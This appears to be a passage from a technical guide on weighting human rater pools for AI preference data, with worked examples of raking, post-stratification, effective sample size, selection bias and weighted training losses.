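$$\frac{\text{target share of the category}}{\text{its current weighted share}}$$

The age step multiplies the weights of young raters by 0.40/0.60, or 0.67, and those of older raters by 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. The age distribution now matches the target, but graduates still make up 64% of the weighted pool. The education step multiplies graduates' weights by 0.55 and non-graduates' by 1.81. This corrects the education distribution but reduces the weighted number of young raters from 400 to 387, so the developer repeats both steps.

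| Weighted count after | Young, degree | Young, no degree | Older, degree | Older, no degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 400 | 200 | 250 | 150 |
| Round 1, age | 266.7 | 133.3 | 375.0 | 225.0 |
| Round 1, education | 145.5 | 241.9 | 204.5 | 408.1 |
| Round 2, age | 150.2 | 249.8 | 200.3 | 399.7 |
| Round 2, education | 150.0 | 250.0 | 200.0 | 400.0 |

The adjustments shrink quickly, and the counts settle at 150, 250, 200 and 400. Dividing each count by the number of raters in its cell gives final weights of 0.375, 1.25, 0.8 and 2.67.

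The developer has to decide when to stop raking. Soler, in *The issue with analyzing small groups in large-N surveys*, continued until every category was within 0.2% of its target. By that rule, this example would end after the second round. Sarig and colleagues' software also stops when the weights barely change between rounds or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. The maximum is useful because raking can't converge if some category has a target but no raters.

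### What raking misses

Raking corrects the margins but keeps the pool's own association between the traits. The pool has 2 graduates for every non-graduate among young raters and 1.67 among older ones, so the first ratio is 1.2 times the second. After raking, the ratios are 0.6 and 0.5, and the first is still 1.2 times the second. The age step multiplies the weights of graduates and non-graduates in an age group by the same factor, which leaves each ratio unchanged. The education step multiplies the weights of graduates in both age groups by one factor and those of non-graduates by another, which changes both ratios by the same proportion.

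Suppose a better source then gives the developer the true cell counts. Of every 1,000 people, 100 are young with a degree, 300 are young without one, 250 are older with a degree and 350 are older without one. The margins are the same as before, but older people are now more likely than young people to have a degree (42% against 25%). Raking had produced the opposite pattern, with 50 too many people in each of the young graduate and older non-graduate cells and 50 too few in each of the other two.

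Post-stratification uses the true cells directly, so the weights are 100/400, 300/200, 250/250 and 350/150, or 0.25, 1.5, 1 and 2.33. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) applies the same ratio to people who label text.

How much the difference matters depends on the question. Suppose that a blunt answer appeals to 80% of young graduates, 40% of young non-graduates, 30% of older graduates and 50% of older non-graduates. The unweighted pool prefers it by 55% to 45%. Raking puts support at 48% and post-stratification at 45%. Raking's error is the misplaced share of each cell multiplied by that cell's preference:

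$$0.05 \times (0.80 - 0.40 - 0.30 + 0.50) = 0.03$$

The bracket measures how much the effect of a degree differs between age groups. Here a degree raises support by 40 points among young people and lowers it by 20 among older people. If the effect were the same in both groups, the bracket would be zero and raking would give the exact answer. The bracket can be at most 2, so raking these cells can be off by at most 10 points.

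The error is often smaller. Kolenikov rakes 1,500 hypothetical survey responses to match a population of 28,500 university alumni on graduation year and degree, and each cell ends up only 46 people from its known total, because the association between the two traits in the sample was already close to that in the population. But the choice of weighting method can change an election estimate by several points. In *Multilevel Calibration Weighting for Survey Data*, Ben-Michael, Feller and Hartman discuss the 2016 US state polls, many of which failed to adjust for education among white voters, particularly in the Midwest. They reweighted a national poll from that October and estimated the Republican vote at 42.5% with raking and 47.5% with post-stratification on fewer, coarser traits. Because the two methods used different sets of traits, the five-point gap isn't purely the effect of the missing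 combinations.

Sarig and colleagues advise against using raked weights to estimate results for part of the pool if the joint distribution is available. In the example, raking gives young graduates too much weight, so it puts young people's support for the blunt answer at 55% when the true figure is 50%. Soler found a similar problem in the Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey whose weights make it representative of all adults. Men were 53% of the survey's blood donors but 46% of actual donors. When Soler raked federal employees to their own official totals, the share who voted Democratic rose from 48% to 57%. A developer reporting what one group of raters prefers should therefore check that group against its own targets.

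### Effective sample size

Uneven weights make an estimate less precise, because it depends heavily on a few people. The usual measure of this loss comes from the statistician Leslie Kish. Let $y_i$ be the answer of rater $i$ and $w_i$ the weight. Assume that the answers are independent and have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and treat the weights as fixed numbers. Multiplying an answer by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant, so the variance of the weighted mean is

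$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right) = \sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}$$

The mean of $n$ equally weighted answers has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The raked weights add up to 1,000, and their squares to 400 × 0.375² + 200 × 1.25² + 250 × 0.8² + 150 × 2.67², or about 1,595. The effective sample size is 1,000²/1,595, or about 627. On a question that divides people evenly, the 95% margin of error grows from 3.1 to 3.9 points.

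The 150 older raters without a degree have the largest weight and account for two-thirds of the sum of squares. Post-stratification happens to give them a slightly smaller weight, and its effective sample size is 649, but matching more cells usually requires more uneven weights.

The design effect is the ratio of the actual to the effective sample size, here about 1.6. It equals one plus the squared coefficient of variation of the weights (their standard deviation divided by their mean), so a developer can calculate it before looking at any answers. Kish's formula is only an approximation because it assumes that the weights are unrelated to the answers, which is rarely quite true when there is a bias to correct. It also assumes that the answers are independent, so the developer should apply it to raters and not to their comparisons.

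An estimate can have a large effective sample size and still be wrong. Sarig and colleagues demonstrate their software on simulated data about happiness, where the true average is 56.3. The unweighted sample of 1,000 gives an average of 48.6. Weighting raises it to 53.4, with an effective sample size of 527 and a 95% confidence interval from 52.2 to 54.6. This removes most of the error, but the interval still excludes the true average, partly because the weights did not fully match the sample to the population.

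### Empty cells, merging and trimming

The number of cells grows quickly as variables are added. PRISM compared its national samples with the census in six age bands, two genders and five ethnic groups, which makes 60 cells. A sample of 300 averages five people per cell. Matching the census would have required 0.83 of a person in the cell for Black women aged 18 to 24. There were no Asian women aged 45 to 54, and weighting cannot correct for an empty cell.

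The researchers selected people instead of weighting them. They took the required number from each cell that had enough people, and everyone from the cells that were too small. This cut the usable US sample from 297 to 230 and left differences of up to about 7 percentage points. They acknowledge that a smaller sample also represents unobserved traits less well.

Kolenikov recommends at least 50 respondents in every cell, so 1,000 raters can support at most 20 cells, and fewer if some cells are much larger than others. A developer with smaller cells can merge them, for example by combining Asian women aged 45 to 54 with those aged 35 to 44. The merged groups then share a weight, which is harmless if they give similar answers.

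Suppose the developer in the worked example merges the two older cells, although support for the blunt answer is 20 points lower among the graduates. All older raters then get a weight of 600/400, or 1.5, so older graduates count as 375 people instead of 250. This moves 12.5% of the total weight to the graduates and lowers the estimate by 0.125 × 20, or 2.5 points, but the effective sample size rises from 649 to 727.

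Trimming limits the largest weights. If the developer caps the post-stratification weights at 2, the older non-graduates count as 300 instead of 350. Multiplying every weight by 1,000/950 restores the total but raises the largest weight above the cap, to 2.1.

| Method | Young, degree | Young, no degree | Older, degree | Older, no degree | Effective sample size | Prefer blunt answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
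| No weights | 400 | 200 | 250 | 150 | 1,000 | 55% |
| Raking | 150 | 250 | 200 | 400 | 627 | 48% |
| Post-stratification | 100 | 300 | 250 | 350 | 649 | 45% |
| Older cells merged | 100 | 300 | 375 | 225 | 727 | 42.5% |
| Weights trimmed at 2 | 105 | 316 | 263 | 316 | 681 | 44.7% |

Trimming changes little here because no weight was extreme. It matters more in very small pools, but it can't make up for having so few raters. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 19 of InstructGPT's contractors reported their age, and about 5% of them, or one person, were 55 or over. Weighting these 19 to US adults by age would give that person 37% of the total weight. Even if the other 18 shared the rest equally, the effective sample size would drop from 19 to about 6. Soler limited each weight to five times the average, and with that cap that contractor would still have about 26% of the total weight.

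### Multilevel calibration

Ben-Michael and colleagues faced the problem of empty cells on a larger scale when they wanted to weight the 2016 poll on eight traits, including education, income, race, religion and region. These traits have 12,347 possible combinations, and the poll had 2,062 respondents. Nearly a quarter of the population was in cells with no respondents when five of the traits were used, and more than three quarters was when all eight were used.

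Their compromise, multilevel calibration, matches every margin exactly, as raking does, and matches the combinations as closely as it can without making the weights too uneven. In simplified form, with weights that average 1, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{c}\left(\hat N_c - N_c\right)^2 + \sum_i (w_i - 1)^2$$

subject to the exact margins and with no negative weights. Here $c$ runs over the combinations of two or more traits, $\hat N_c$ is the weighted count of a combination and $N_c$ its target. The first term penalises mismatched combinations and the second penalises uneven weights.

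The developer chooses $\lambda$. A very large value makes the first term negligible, which leaves only the margins. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the result approaches post-stratification, if that is possible. The pool doesn't need raters in every cell, because the formula can match the overall share of young graduates even when the pool has no young graduates of a particular religion in a particular region.

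To choose $\lambda$, Ben-Michael and colleagues recommend calculating the weights for a range of values and plotting the remaining mismatch against the effective sample size. They picked a value that achieved 95% of the available improvement in match over raking. This reduced the effective sample size by almost a quarter, from 1,431 with raking to 1,099. The reduction seems to have been justified, because balancing the combinations improved on raking alone when they used the national poll to estimate the Republican vote in each state.

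For preference data, the main obstacle is probably finding population targets. Official statistics may provide age by education, but not age by education by religion, and Ben-Michael and colleagues note that good population figures for complex combinations are scarce. A developer can include only the combinations with reliable totals. A developer can instead estimate the answers of groups with few raters from similar groups, as multilevel regression does, but that requires a separate model for each question.

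### Weighting a scarce group or recruiting more of it

Large weights are a sign that the pool lacks a certain kind of person, and the developer can often go and find some. With post-stratification, if $P_g$ is the population share of a cell and $n_g$ the number of raters in it, Kish's formula becomes

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_g P_g^2/n_g}$$

Adding 100 older raters without a degree to the example pool raises the effective sample size from 649 to 823, a gain of 174. Adding 100 people in the pool's existing proportions raises it by 65, and adding 100 young graduates raises it by 2. The gain from one more rater is proportional to the square of that rater's weight, so before any are added, one older non-graduate would raise the effective sample size as much as 87 young graduates.

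PRISM estimated its participants' pay at £14,850, or £9.90 each. At that rough rate, 100 older non-graduates would cost £990. Achieving the same gain with ordinary recruitment would take about 269 people and cost about £2,660. Targeted recruitment is therefore cheaper unless each of those 100 raters costs more than about £27, or 2.7 times the normal rate.

Sometimes a platform has too few eligible people, even if the developer has the money to recruit them. Prolific reallocates places in its representative samples that take too long to fill, such as those for people aged 65 and over, which is one reason PRISM's samples missed their targets. All 6,584 of Prolific's eligible people in Africa lived in South Africa. To reach groups like these, a developer would have to recruit by other means, perhaps through community organisations or by post, and the cost per person could be many times higher.

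Quotas become hard to fill as the number of traits grows. Sana and colleagues wanted a panel of PRISM raters that matched US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, with each share within a tenth of its target. The largest panel they could form had 145 of the 1,394 raters. Most of them were recruited outside the US, since country was not one of the seven traits. Only 56 came from PRISM's US study, and 27 came from the UK.

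Selecting a panel also discards information. In the worked example, the 150 older non-graduates are the scarcest cell and should make up 35% of the panel, so the largest exactly proportional panel has about 428 people. Weighting all 1,000 raters gives an effective sample size of 649. Sana and colleagues also tried weighting each rater by their chance of selection in a lottery over all possible panels, but the single panel did better in their training runs.

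Quotas are cheapest to set before recruitment begins. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gave its data vendor target distributions for age, gender, education and ethnicity. A developer without quotas can still audit the pool halfway through recruitment. Suppose the first 500 raters arrive in the proportions of the example, with 200 young graduates among them. The developer could then stop accepting young graduates and divide the remaining 500 places among the other cells so that their weights are equal. The final pool of 1,000 would have a largest weight of 1.125 and an effective sample size of about 941, instead of 649 for the same number of raters.

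## Checking whether demographic weights can remove the bias

A developer can calculate every weight correctly and still get a worse estimate than the raw pool gave. Suppose that raters choose between answers A and B, and that the pool and the target population look like this:

| | Young | Older | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of target population | 40% | 60% | |
| Share of pool | 70% | 30% | |
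| Prefer A, target population | 60% | 40% | 48% |
| Prefer A, pool | 50% | 70% | 56% unweighted, 62% weighted |

The older raters are unusually keen on technology, so they like A far more than others their age do. Weighting by age increases the error from 8 points to 14.

The raw error has two parts. The pool has too many young people, which adds 6 points. The raters within each age group are also unrepresentative, but this adds only 2 points because the young raters' support for A is too low and the older raters' is too high, and these errors nearly cancel. Weighting removes the 6 points, but it also doubles the influence of the older raters, whose support for A is 30 points too high. This raises the error from unrepresentative raters within age groups from 2 points to 14.

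Bias that remains after demographic weighting comes from selection on unmeasured traits, meaning people join the pool for reasons that affect their answers but that the weighting traits don't capture. This bias may be worst in the groups with the largest weights. These groups need large weights because few of their members join, and those few may well differ from the rest of the group.

Weighting can still help when selection is milder. If the young raters in the example were typical of young people, weighting would reduce the error as long as support for A among the older raters was less than 20 points higher than in their age group as a whole. But the developer can't tell from the pool which situation applies.

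### Why a larger pool doesn't help

Meng, a statistician at Harvard, derived an exact formula for the error of a sample average, whether or not the sample is random. As Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows, the derivation takes only a few steps. Let $R$ be 1 for each member of the population who is in the pool and 0 for everyone else, and let $Y$ be 1 for each person who prefers A and 0 for everyone else. If the pool contains a share $f$ of the population, its average is the population mean of $RY$ divided by $f$. The error is therefore the covariance of $R$ and $Y$ divided by $f$. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, so

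$$\bar Y_{\text{pool}} - \bar Y_{\text{population}} = \rho_{R,Y} \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma_Y$$

The first factor is the correlation between whether people join and how they answer, the second depends on how much of the population is missing, and the third is the spread of answers in the population.

Even a tiny correlation can cause a large error. If the example pool has 1,000 raters from a population of 50 million, the second factor is about 224 and the third is 0.5, so a correlation of about 0.0007 produces the whole 8-point error. With random sampling, the correlation would typically be about 0.00014.

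For a weighted average, Meng replaces $R$ with $R$ times the weight, and the second factor becomes $\sqrt{(1-f+CV^2)/f}$, where $CV$ is the coefficient of variation of the weights. Uneven weights always increase this factor, so weighting reduces the error only if it lowers the correlation enough to compensate. Here, weighting raises the correlation to about 0.0010. Kish's formula gives the weighted pool an effective sample size of 700, but that measures only precision. With bias included, the weighted estimate is about as accurate as a random sample of 13 people, compared with 39 for the unweighted estimate.

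Suppose the developer recruits a million raters through the same channels. If the new raters resemble the old ones, the unweighted estimate is still 56%, but the usual margin of error falls from 3.1 points to 0.1. The larger sample makes the developer much more confident in the same wrong estimate. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. In a large online election survey, the correlation between taking part and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. If polls with that correlation had together reached 1% of eligible voters, their 2.3 million answers would have been about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Meng could calculate the correlation only because the election result was known. The sample alone isn't enough to calculate it, since everyone in the sample has $R = 1$.

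### The US vaccine surveys

COVID-19 vaccination was another rare case in which large surveys could be checked against an official count. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared vaccination estimates from three surveys of US adults with figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). All three surveys weighted on age and gender.

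| Survey | Typical size | Other weighting traits include | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | State | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Education, race, state | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Education, race, income, region, party | 4.2 points |

The two large surveys had such small margins of error that their intervals almost never included the true figure, while the small survey's intervals included it in 10 of 11 waves. In April 2021, Delphi-Facebook's 250,000 weekly responses gave an estimate only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

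Leaving demographic traits out of the weights explains some of this. Delphi-Facebook didn't weight on education or race, and people without a college degree, who were less likely to have been vaccinated, were underrepresented in its sample. But Household Pulse weighted on both traits and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points in late May. Bradley and colleagues suggest politics and rural residence as possible reasons. Household Pulse couldn't have weighted on politics, because US census agencies aren't allowed to ask about it.

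Recruitment probably mattered more than the choice of weights. Axios-Ipsos drew on a panel recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, and the panel's operator gave tablets and internet access to members who had none. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave using only age and gender, its estimate of vaccination was 2 points too high, while Delphi-Facebook's was 11 points too high at the time.

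In *Big data, big problems* (2021), Reinhart and Tibshirani, who designed the Facebook survey, accept that it overestimated vaccination. They built it to track changes and compare places, and argue that it can still do so if the bias is fairly constant. By early May, its ranking of states agreed well with the CDC's (a rank correlation of 0.8). By summer, a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank the states as accurately. However, Bradley and colleagues found that both large surveys had also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising.

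Both sides have a point. A pool that likes every chatbot too much could still rank chatbots correctly, but it would rank them wrongly if technology enthusiasts particularly liked one style of answer. The disagreement matters for preference data because a reward model learns such differences between answers.

Vaccination surveys outside the United States were also biased. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys in India and found that the larger one (a median of 25,000 responses) was off by 37 percentage points on average even after weighting, while the smaller one (about 2,700 responses) was off by 14. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 surveys of people aged 18 to 59, and 29 differed significantly from the official vaccination rate. Most were too high, but seven of the eight earliest were too low. A developer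 who measures a pool's bias once therefore shouldn't assume that its size or direction will stay the same.

### How demographics can explain 1% of judgments and still change rankings

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* is the largest analysis of how demographics relate to people's judgments of chatbots. It covers 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models up to June 2026, from 23,707 people in the UK and US. The votes come from HUMAINE, an evaluation run by Prolific, a recruitment platform. In each comparison, a participant talks to two anonymous models, compares them on four aspects such as task performance and trust, and picks an overall winner.

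Prolific reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how individuals judge. This refers mainly to what people weigh and how readily they commit to a winner. In about 42% of votes, nearly all of a rater's judgments agreed. In 41%, the choice rested on some of the four aspects while the others tied, and in 17% at least one aspect contradicted the overall choice. People tended to repeat their own pattern across topics and models, at 2.7 times the rate expected by chance. But these patterns had almost no relation to demographics, with an association of about 0.05 on Cramér's V, a measure that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The 1% figure is less precise than it sounds, because Prolific ties it to only one specific measure, which is how much raters write in their optional comments.

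Demographics change the model rankings. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship rank three to four places higher among Americans than among Britons, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models rank three to four places higher among Britons.

A rater's country can explain little of the variation in individual votes and still affect how models rank. Suppose that 55% of Americans and 45% of Britons prefer one model to another, and that the pool has equal numbers of each. The variance of individual votes is 0.25 and the variance between the countries is 0.05², or 0.0025, so country explains 1% of the variation. Guessing each vote from the rater's country would be right only 55% of the time. With 1,000 raters per country, however, the 10-point gap is more than four times its standard error, and the two countries prefer different models. When many models have similar scores, a gap this size can move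 one of them several places in the ranking.

Demographic weighting will therefore often change results only slightly. If Americans made up 70% of that pool but 50% of the target population, and their result differed from everyone else's by 10 points, weighting would move the overall result by 2 points (0.20 × 10). That is worth correcting when a vote is close.

The other 99% of the variation isn't necessarily bias, because individual differences average out unless they are related to joining the pool. But even a very weak relationship can matter, as the correlation of 0.0007 showed. Prolific's analysis can't detect such a relationship because everyone in the data had agreed to take part. The participants also chose their own topics, so the 1% may not apply to religion, politics or other subjects on which groups are known to disagree.

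Prolific sells access to raters and is developing psychological profiles of them, so it could benefit from the conclusion that demographics aren't enough. But it also sells demographically balanced samples, which gives it some commercial interest in the opposite conclusion. It doesn't release the conversations, which makes the analysis harder for outsiders to check.

### Errors in the answers themselves

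Even a perfectly random sample gives the wrong result if people's recorded answers don't reflect what they think. Survey statisticians call this measurement error. Reinhart and Tibshirani object that Meng's formula leaves it out, so a correlation calculated from a survey's total error mixes measurement error with selection error. The two need different remedies, because weights change how much each answer counts but can't correct a wrong one. In the opening example, the weights make an older rater's mistake count 3.5 times as much as a younger rater's.

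Some raters would give a different answer if asked again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten Prolific participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

Ten people is a very small sample, but the possible effect on training data is large. Suppose that every rater has a fixed preference and records the opposite with probability $\varepsilon$, independently each time. Two answers agree with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$, which equals 68% when $\varepsilon$ is 20%. If the true share that prefers a response is $\mu$, the recorded share is

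$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

A true majority of 70% would appear as 62%, and the Bradley–Terry lead would fall from 0.85 to 0.49. Random mistakes of this kind shrink majorities without reversing them. The actual shrinkage is probably smaller, since some raters may have changed their answer to "about the same" rather than to the other side.

Mistakes that lean in one direction are worse. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for them in two datasets. In PRISM, they found 683 cases where the same person had scored nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of these the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that such a rater has any preference to measure. PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts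 are, had only three pairs with the same meaning, and 17% of ratings on those pairs differed by more than 30 points.

The less consistent raters in PluriHarms gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average. Removing them reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so weighting on those traits would not have corrected it. Removing these raters may not make the data more accurate, because someone who rates almost everything as extremely harmful will also look very consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the resulting reward models.

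Inattention and tiredness are simpler explanations for some errors. *Pander Score* (2026) reports a study in which 99 raters finished 71% of their annotations faster than the estimated reading time, and only 45% passed both attention checks. Raters can also get worse during a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines people who each labelled 200 images. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another passed eight of ten attention checks but still declined in the second half, so these checks can miss a decline. The paper selected these people because their performance changed, so they are weak evidence of how common fatigue is.

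*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) provides some evidence against a general fatigue effect. Judges tried to tell which of two documents a human had written without AI help, and their accuracy was nearly the same in the early, middle and late parts of a session (45.9%, 45.7% and 46.0%). But they did slightly worse than chance from the start, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress could shift raters' preferences as well as making them careless. If $s$ is the rater's state and $r(x,y \mid s)$ the score that a rater in that state would give a response, the reward model learns from the average

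$$\bar p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\sigma\big(r(x,y \mid s) - r(x,y' \mid s)\big)\right]$$

Suppose 50% of rested raters and 70% of distressed raters prefer a soothing answer. If half of all judgments come from distressed raters, measured support will be 60%, and hiring more raters under the same conditions won't change that. It is still a hypothesis that distress shifts raters' preferences this way. Most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate content or label harmful material, not from those who compare chatbot responses, and public datasets rarely record how long raters had worked or what they had just read.

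Raters' standards can also change over months. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two anonymous models. They used only models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of votes for "both are bad" averaged 17%, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. The share also rose among returning voters, whom the site identifies by network address, so a change in who was voting can't explain the whole increase. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend.

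That is reassuring for data that record only which response won, but less so for scores or labels such as "acceptable". A developer can measure the drift by including some of the same response pairs in every month's work. When Chen and colleagues estimated each month's harshness from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average upward trend fell from 1.4 points a month to 0.2. Repeating a small random share of comparisons a few days later would show how stable the raters' answers are, and recording the time and order of each judgment would show whether answers change during a shift.

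### Comparing the pool with a probability sample

To detect selection, the developer needs answers from people who did not choose to join. The most direct method is to ask the same questions of a probability sample, in which everyone has a known chance of selection. In the opening example, a random sample of 500 people would put support for A at about 48%, with a margin of error of 4.4 points, which would be enough to rule out the weighted pool's 62%.

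A probability sample is an imperfect benchmark because some people refuse to take part, but the researchers did invite those people and know how many declined. The shared questions should include some actual pairs of responses as well as questions about trust in technology and use of AI, because a pool can match the population on one subject and not another. Bradley and colleagues mention a survey panel that began weighting its responses to match the CDC's vaccination figures. This removed the panel's error on vaccination by design but didn't guarantee that its other answers were accurate.

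For Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024*, a survey of attitudes to AI, researchers collected a nationally representative sample and a separate one from Prolific. The Prolific sample was close to the census on age and sex, but its members were more educated, more liberal and more experienced with AI. They also saw less risk in AI and expressed less moral concern for it, and *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* reports that these two differences remained after controlling for demographics. A developer who weighted Prolific raters only by demographics would therefore probably still have a pool less concerned than the public on both counts. The survey didn't test whether people with these attitudes also prefer different chatbot responses.

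### Weighting on attitudes

If attitudes affect who joins, the developer can ask about them and add them to the weights. Suppose that in the opening example, 80% of people keen on technology and 30% of everyone else prefer A, regardless of age. Suppose also that 60% of young people in the population are keen, but only 40% of young raters are, while 20% of older people in the population are keen, compared with 80% of older raters. These figures reproduce every percentage in the opening table.

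Keen people then make up 36% of the population and 52% of the pool. Weighting on keenness alone gives 0.36 × 80 + 0.64 × 30, or 48%, the correct figure. Age no longer matters, because it was related to the answers only through keenness.

Weighting on real attitudes won't be this exact, because no census counts people who are keen on technology. The total has to come from a survey, as it does for religion. But if the survey put keen people at 46% instead of the true 36%, the result would be only 5 points too high, compared with 14 after weighting on age. The developer should ask raters about their attitudes before the rating work begins, since using chatbots for hours could change those attitudes.

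An attitude, like any weighting trait, must also be related to the answers. Prolific is recontacting HUMAINE participants to measure their psychology, decision-making and attitudes to AI. It expects the results mainly to predict whether someone will pick a winner or call a tie, and not necessarily which response they prefer. If so, weighting on these traits would change the share of ties more than it changed the winner.

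### How much hidden bias would reverse the result

A developer who can't obtain a probability sample can still ask how strong the selection would have to be to overturn a result. Let $m_g$ be the share of raters in group $g$ who prefer A, $\mu_g$ the share in that group of the population, and $k_g$ the number of times as likely A's supporters are to join the pool as its opponents in the same group. Then

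$$\frac{m_g}{1-m_g} = k_g \times \frac{\mu_g}{1-\mu_g}$$

The developer chooses a limit for $k_g$ in either direction and works out the lowest and highest possible support in each age group. Weighting these bounds by the population shares gives a range for support in the whole population.

| Largest assumed difference in joining rates | Possible support for A |
|---|---|
| None | 62% |
| 1.5 times | 53% to 71% |
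| 2 times | 46% to 76% |
| 3.5 times | 33% to 85% |

A still has a majority if people who prefer it are 1.5 times as likely to join as those who don't, but not if they are twice as likely. The majority disappears at a ratio of about 1.7. In the example, the true ratio among older people is 3.5, so a developer who considered only ratios up to 1.5 would have missed the true figure of 48%.

Choosing the limit is the hard part. With no limit, 1,000 answers from 50 million people are compatible with almost any level of support. The developer can get some guidance by calculating $k_g$ for each question that the pool shares with a probability sample. Meng suggests borrowing the correlation from similar studies, but the developer can't simply copy it between samples of very different sizes. A correlation of 0.005, the size found in the election survey, would imply an error of 56 points in the example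 pool, which is more than the largest possible overestimate.

Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, also complain that arbitrary limits can make such ranges too wide to be useful. They bound a model's average error in a target population for which only some of the traits behind selection are fully known, by weighting the data on those traits and assuming the worst about the others. In the technology example, suppose that the developer has recorded the raters' keenness but doesn't know how common it is in the population. Support for A is 80% among keen raters and 30% among the rest, so the true figure must lie between 30% and 80% if those rates hold outside the pool. They tested the bound on synthetic and medical data, not on preferences, and it doesn't protect against selection on traits that were never recorded in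 the pool.

If the plausible range includes 50%, the developer doesn't know which answer the population prefers, and recruiting more raters through the same channels won't settle it. The developer could treat that pair of answers as undecided in training, or pay for a probability sample on the few questions where it matters most which answer the majority prefers.

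## Training on weighted preferences

Once each rater has a weight, the developer must apply it in training. In the original example, the 700 younger raters have a weight of 0.57 and the 300 older ones a weight of 2, which brings the younger raters' share down to 40%, so each older rater should have 3.5 times the influence of a younger one. Suppose for now that each rater compared one pair of responses. The developer can then copy the older raters' records, sample them more often, or multiply the loss on them.

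Records can be copied only a whole number of times. If the developer rounds the weights, each younger rater keeps one record and each older rater gets two, so younger people still supply 54% of the data (700 of 1,300 records). Multiplying all the weights by a constant before rounding helps, since only their ratios matter. Multiplying by 3.5 gives weights of exactly 2 and 7, but the dataset grows to 3,500 records.

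Sampling avoids the rounding. The developer keeps the original 1,000 records and draws each training batch at random, with every record's chance proportional to its weight. A batch of 32 then contains about 13 comparisons from younger raters and 19 from older ones, instead of 22 and 10.

To use loss weights, the developer draws batches from the pool as it is and averages the losses $\ell_b$ in each batch with weights $w_b$:

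$$\frac{\sum_b w_b\,\ell_b}{\sum_b w_b}$$

Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps training steps at a steady size, but it weakens the correction when batches are small. In a batch of one, the weight cancels out, and younger raters keep their 70% of the influence. Their share falls to 58% on average with batches of two and to about 41% with batches of 32, close to the intended 40%. A developer who splits a large batch into pieces to save memory should therefore sum the weights over the whole batch rather than within each piece.

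### Large weights and unstable training

With exact copies and correctly scaled losses, all three methods have the same average objective. They differ in how much individual training steps vary. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, compare the variance of the gradient, the direction and size of the change that each example calls for. Let $P_g$ be a group's population share, $p_g$ its pool share and $G_g$ the squared length of its gradient. The average squared length for a single draw is

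$$\text{sampling: } \sum_g P_g\,G_g \qquad\qquad \text{loss weights: } \sum_g \frac{P_g^2}{p_g}\,G_g$$

If all gradients have the same length, loss weights multiply this quantity by $\sum_g P_g^2/p_g$, which is 1.43 in the example. This factor is also Kish's design effect for the pool, so the pool's 1,000 raters have an effective sample size of 700.

More extreme weights can make training fail. An and colleagues constructed a model with one parameter and two possible solutions, the better of which suits a group that makes up 60% of the population but only 10% of the data. That group's examples need a weight of 6. With loss weights, training that started next to the better solution jumped to the worse one within a few steps, because each rare example moved the parameter so far. With sampling, it stayed where it was. For loss weights, the better solution is stable only if

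$$(1-\eta P)^2 + \eta^2\,p(1-p)\left(\frac{P}{p}\right)^2 \le 1$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. At the rate of 0.5 that they used, the left side is 1.30. If the group had made up 30% of the data, as older raters do in the example, it would have been 0.70, and loss weights would have been stable too.

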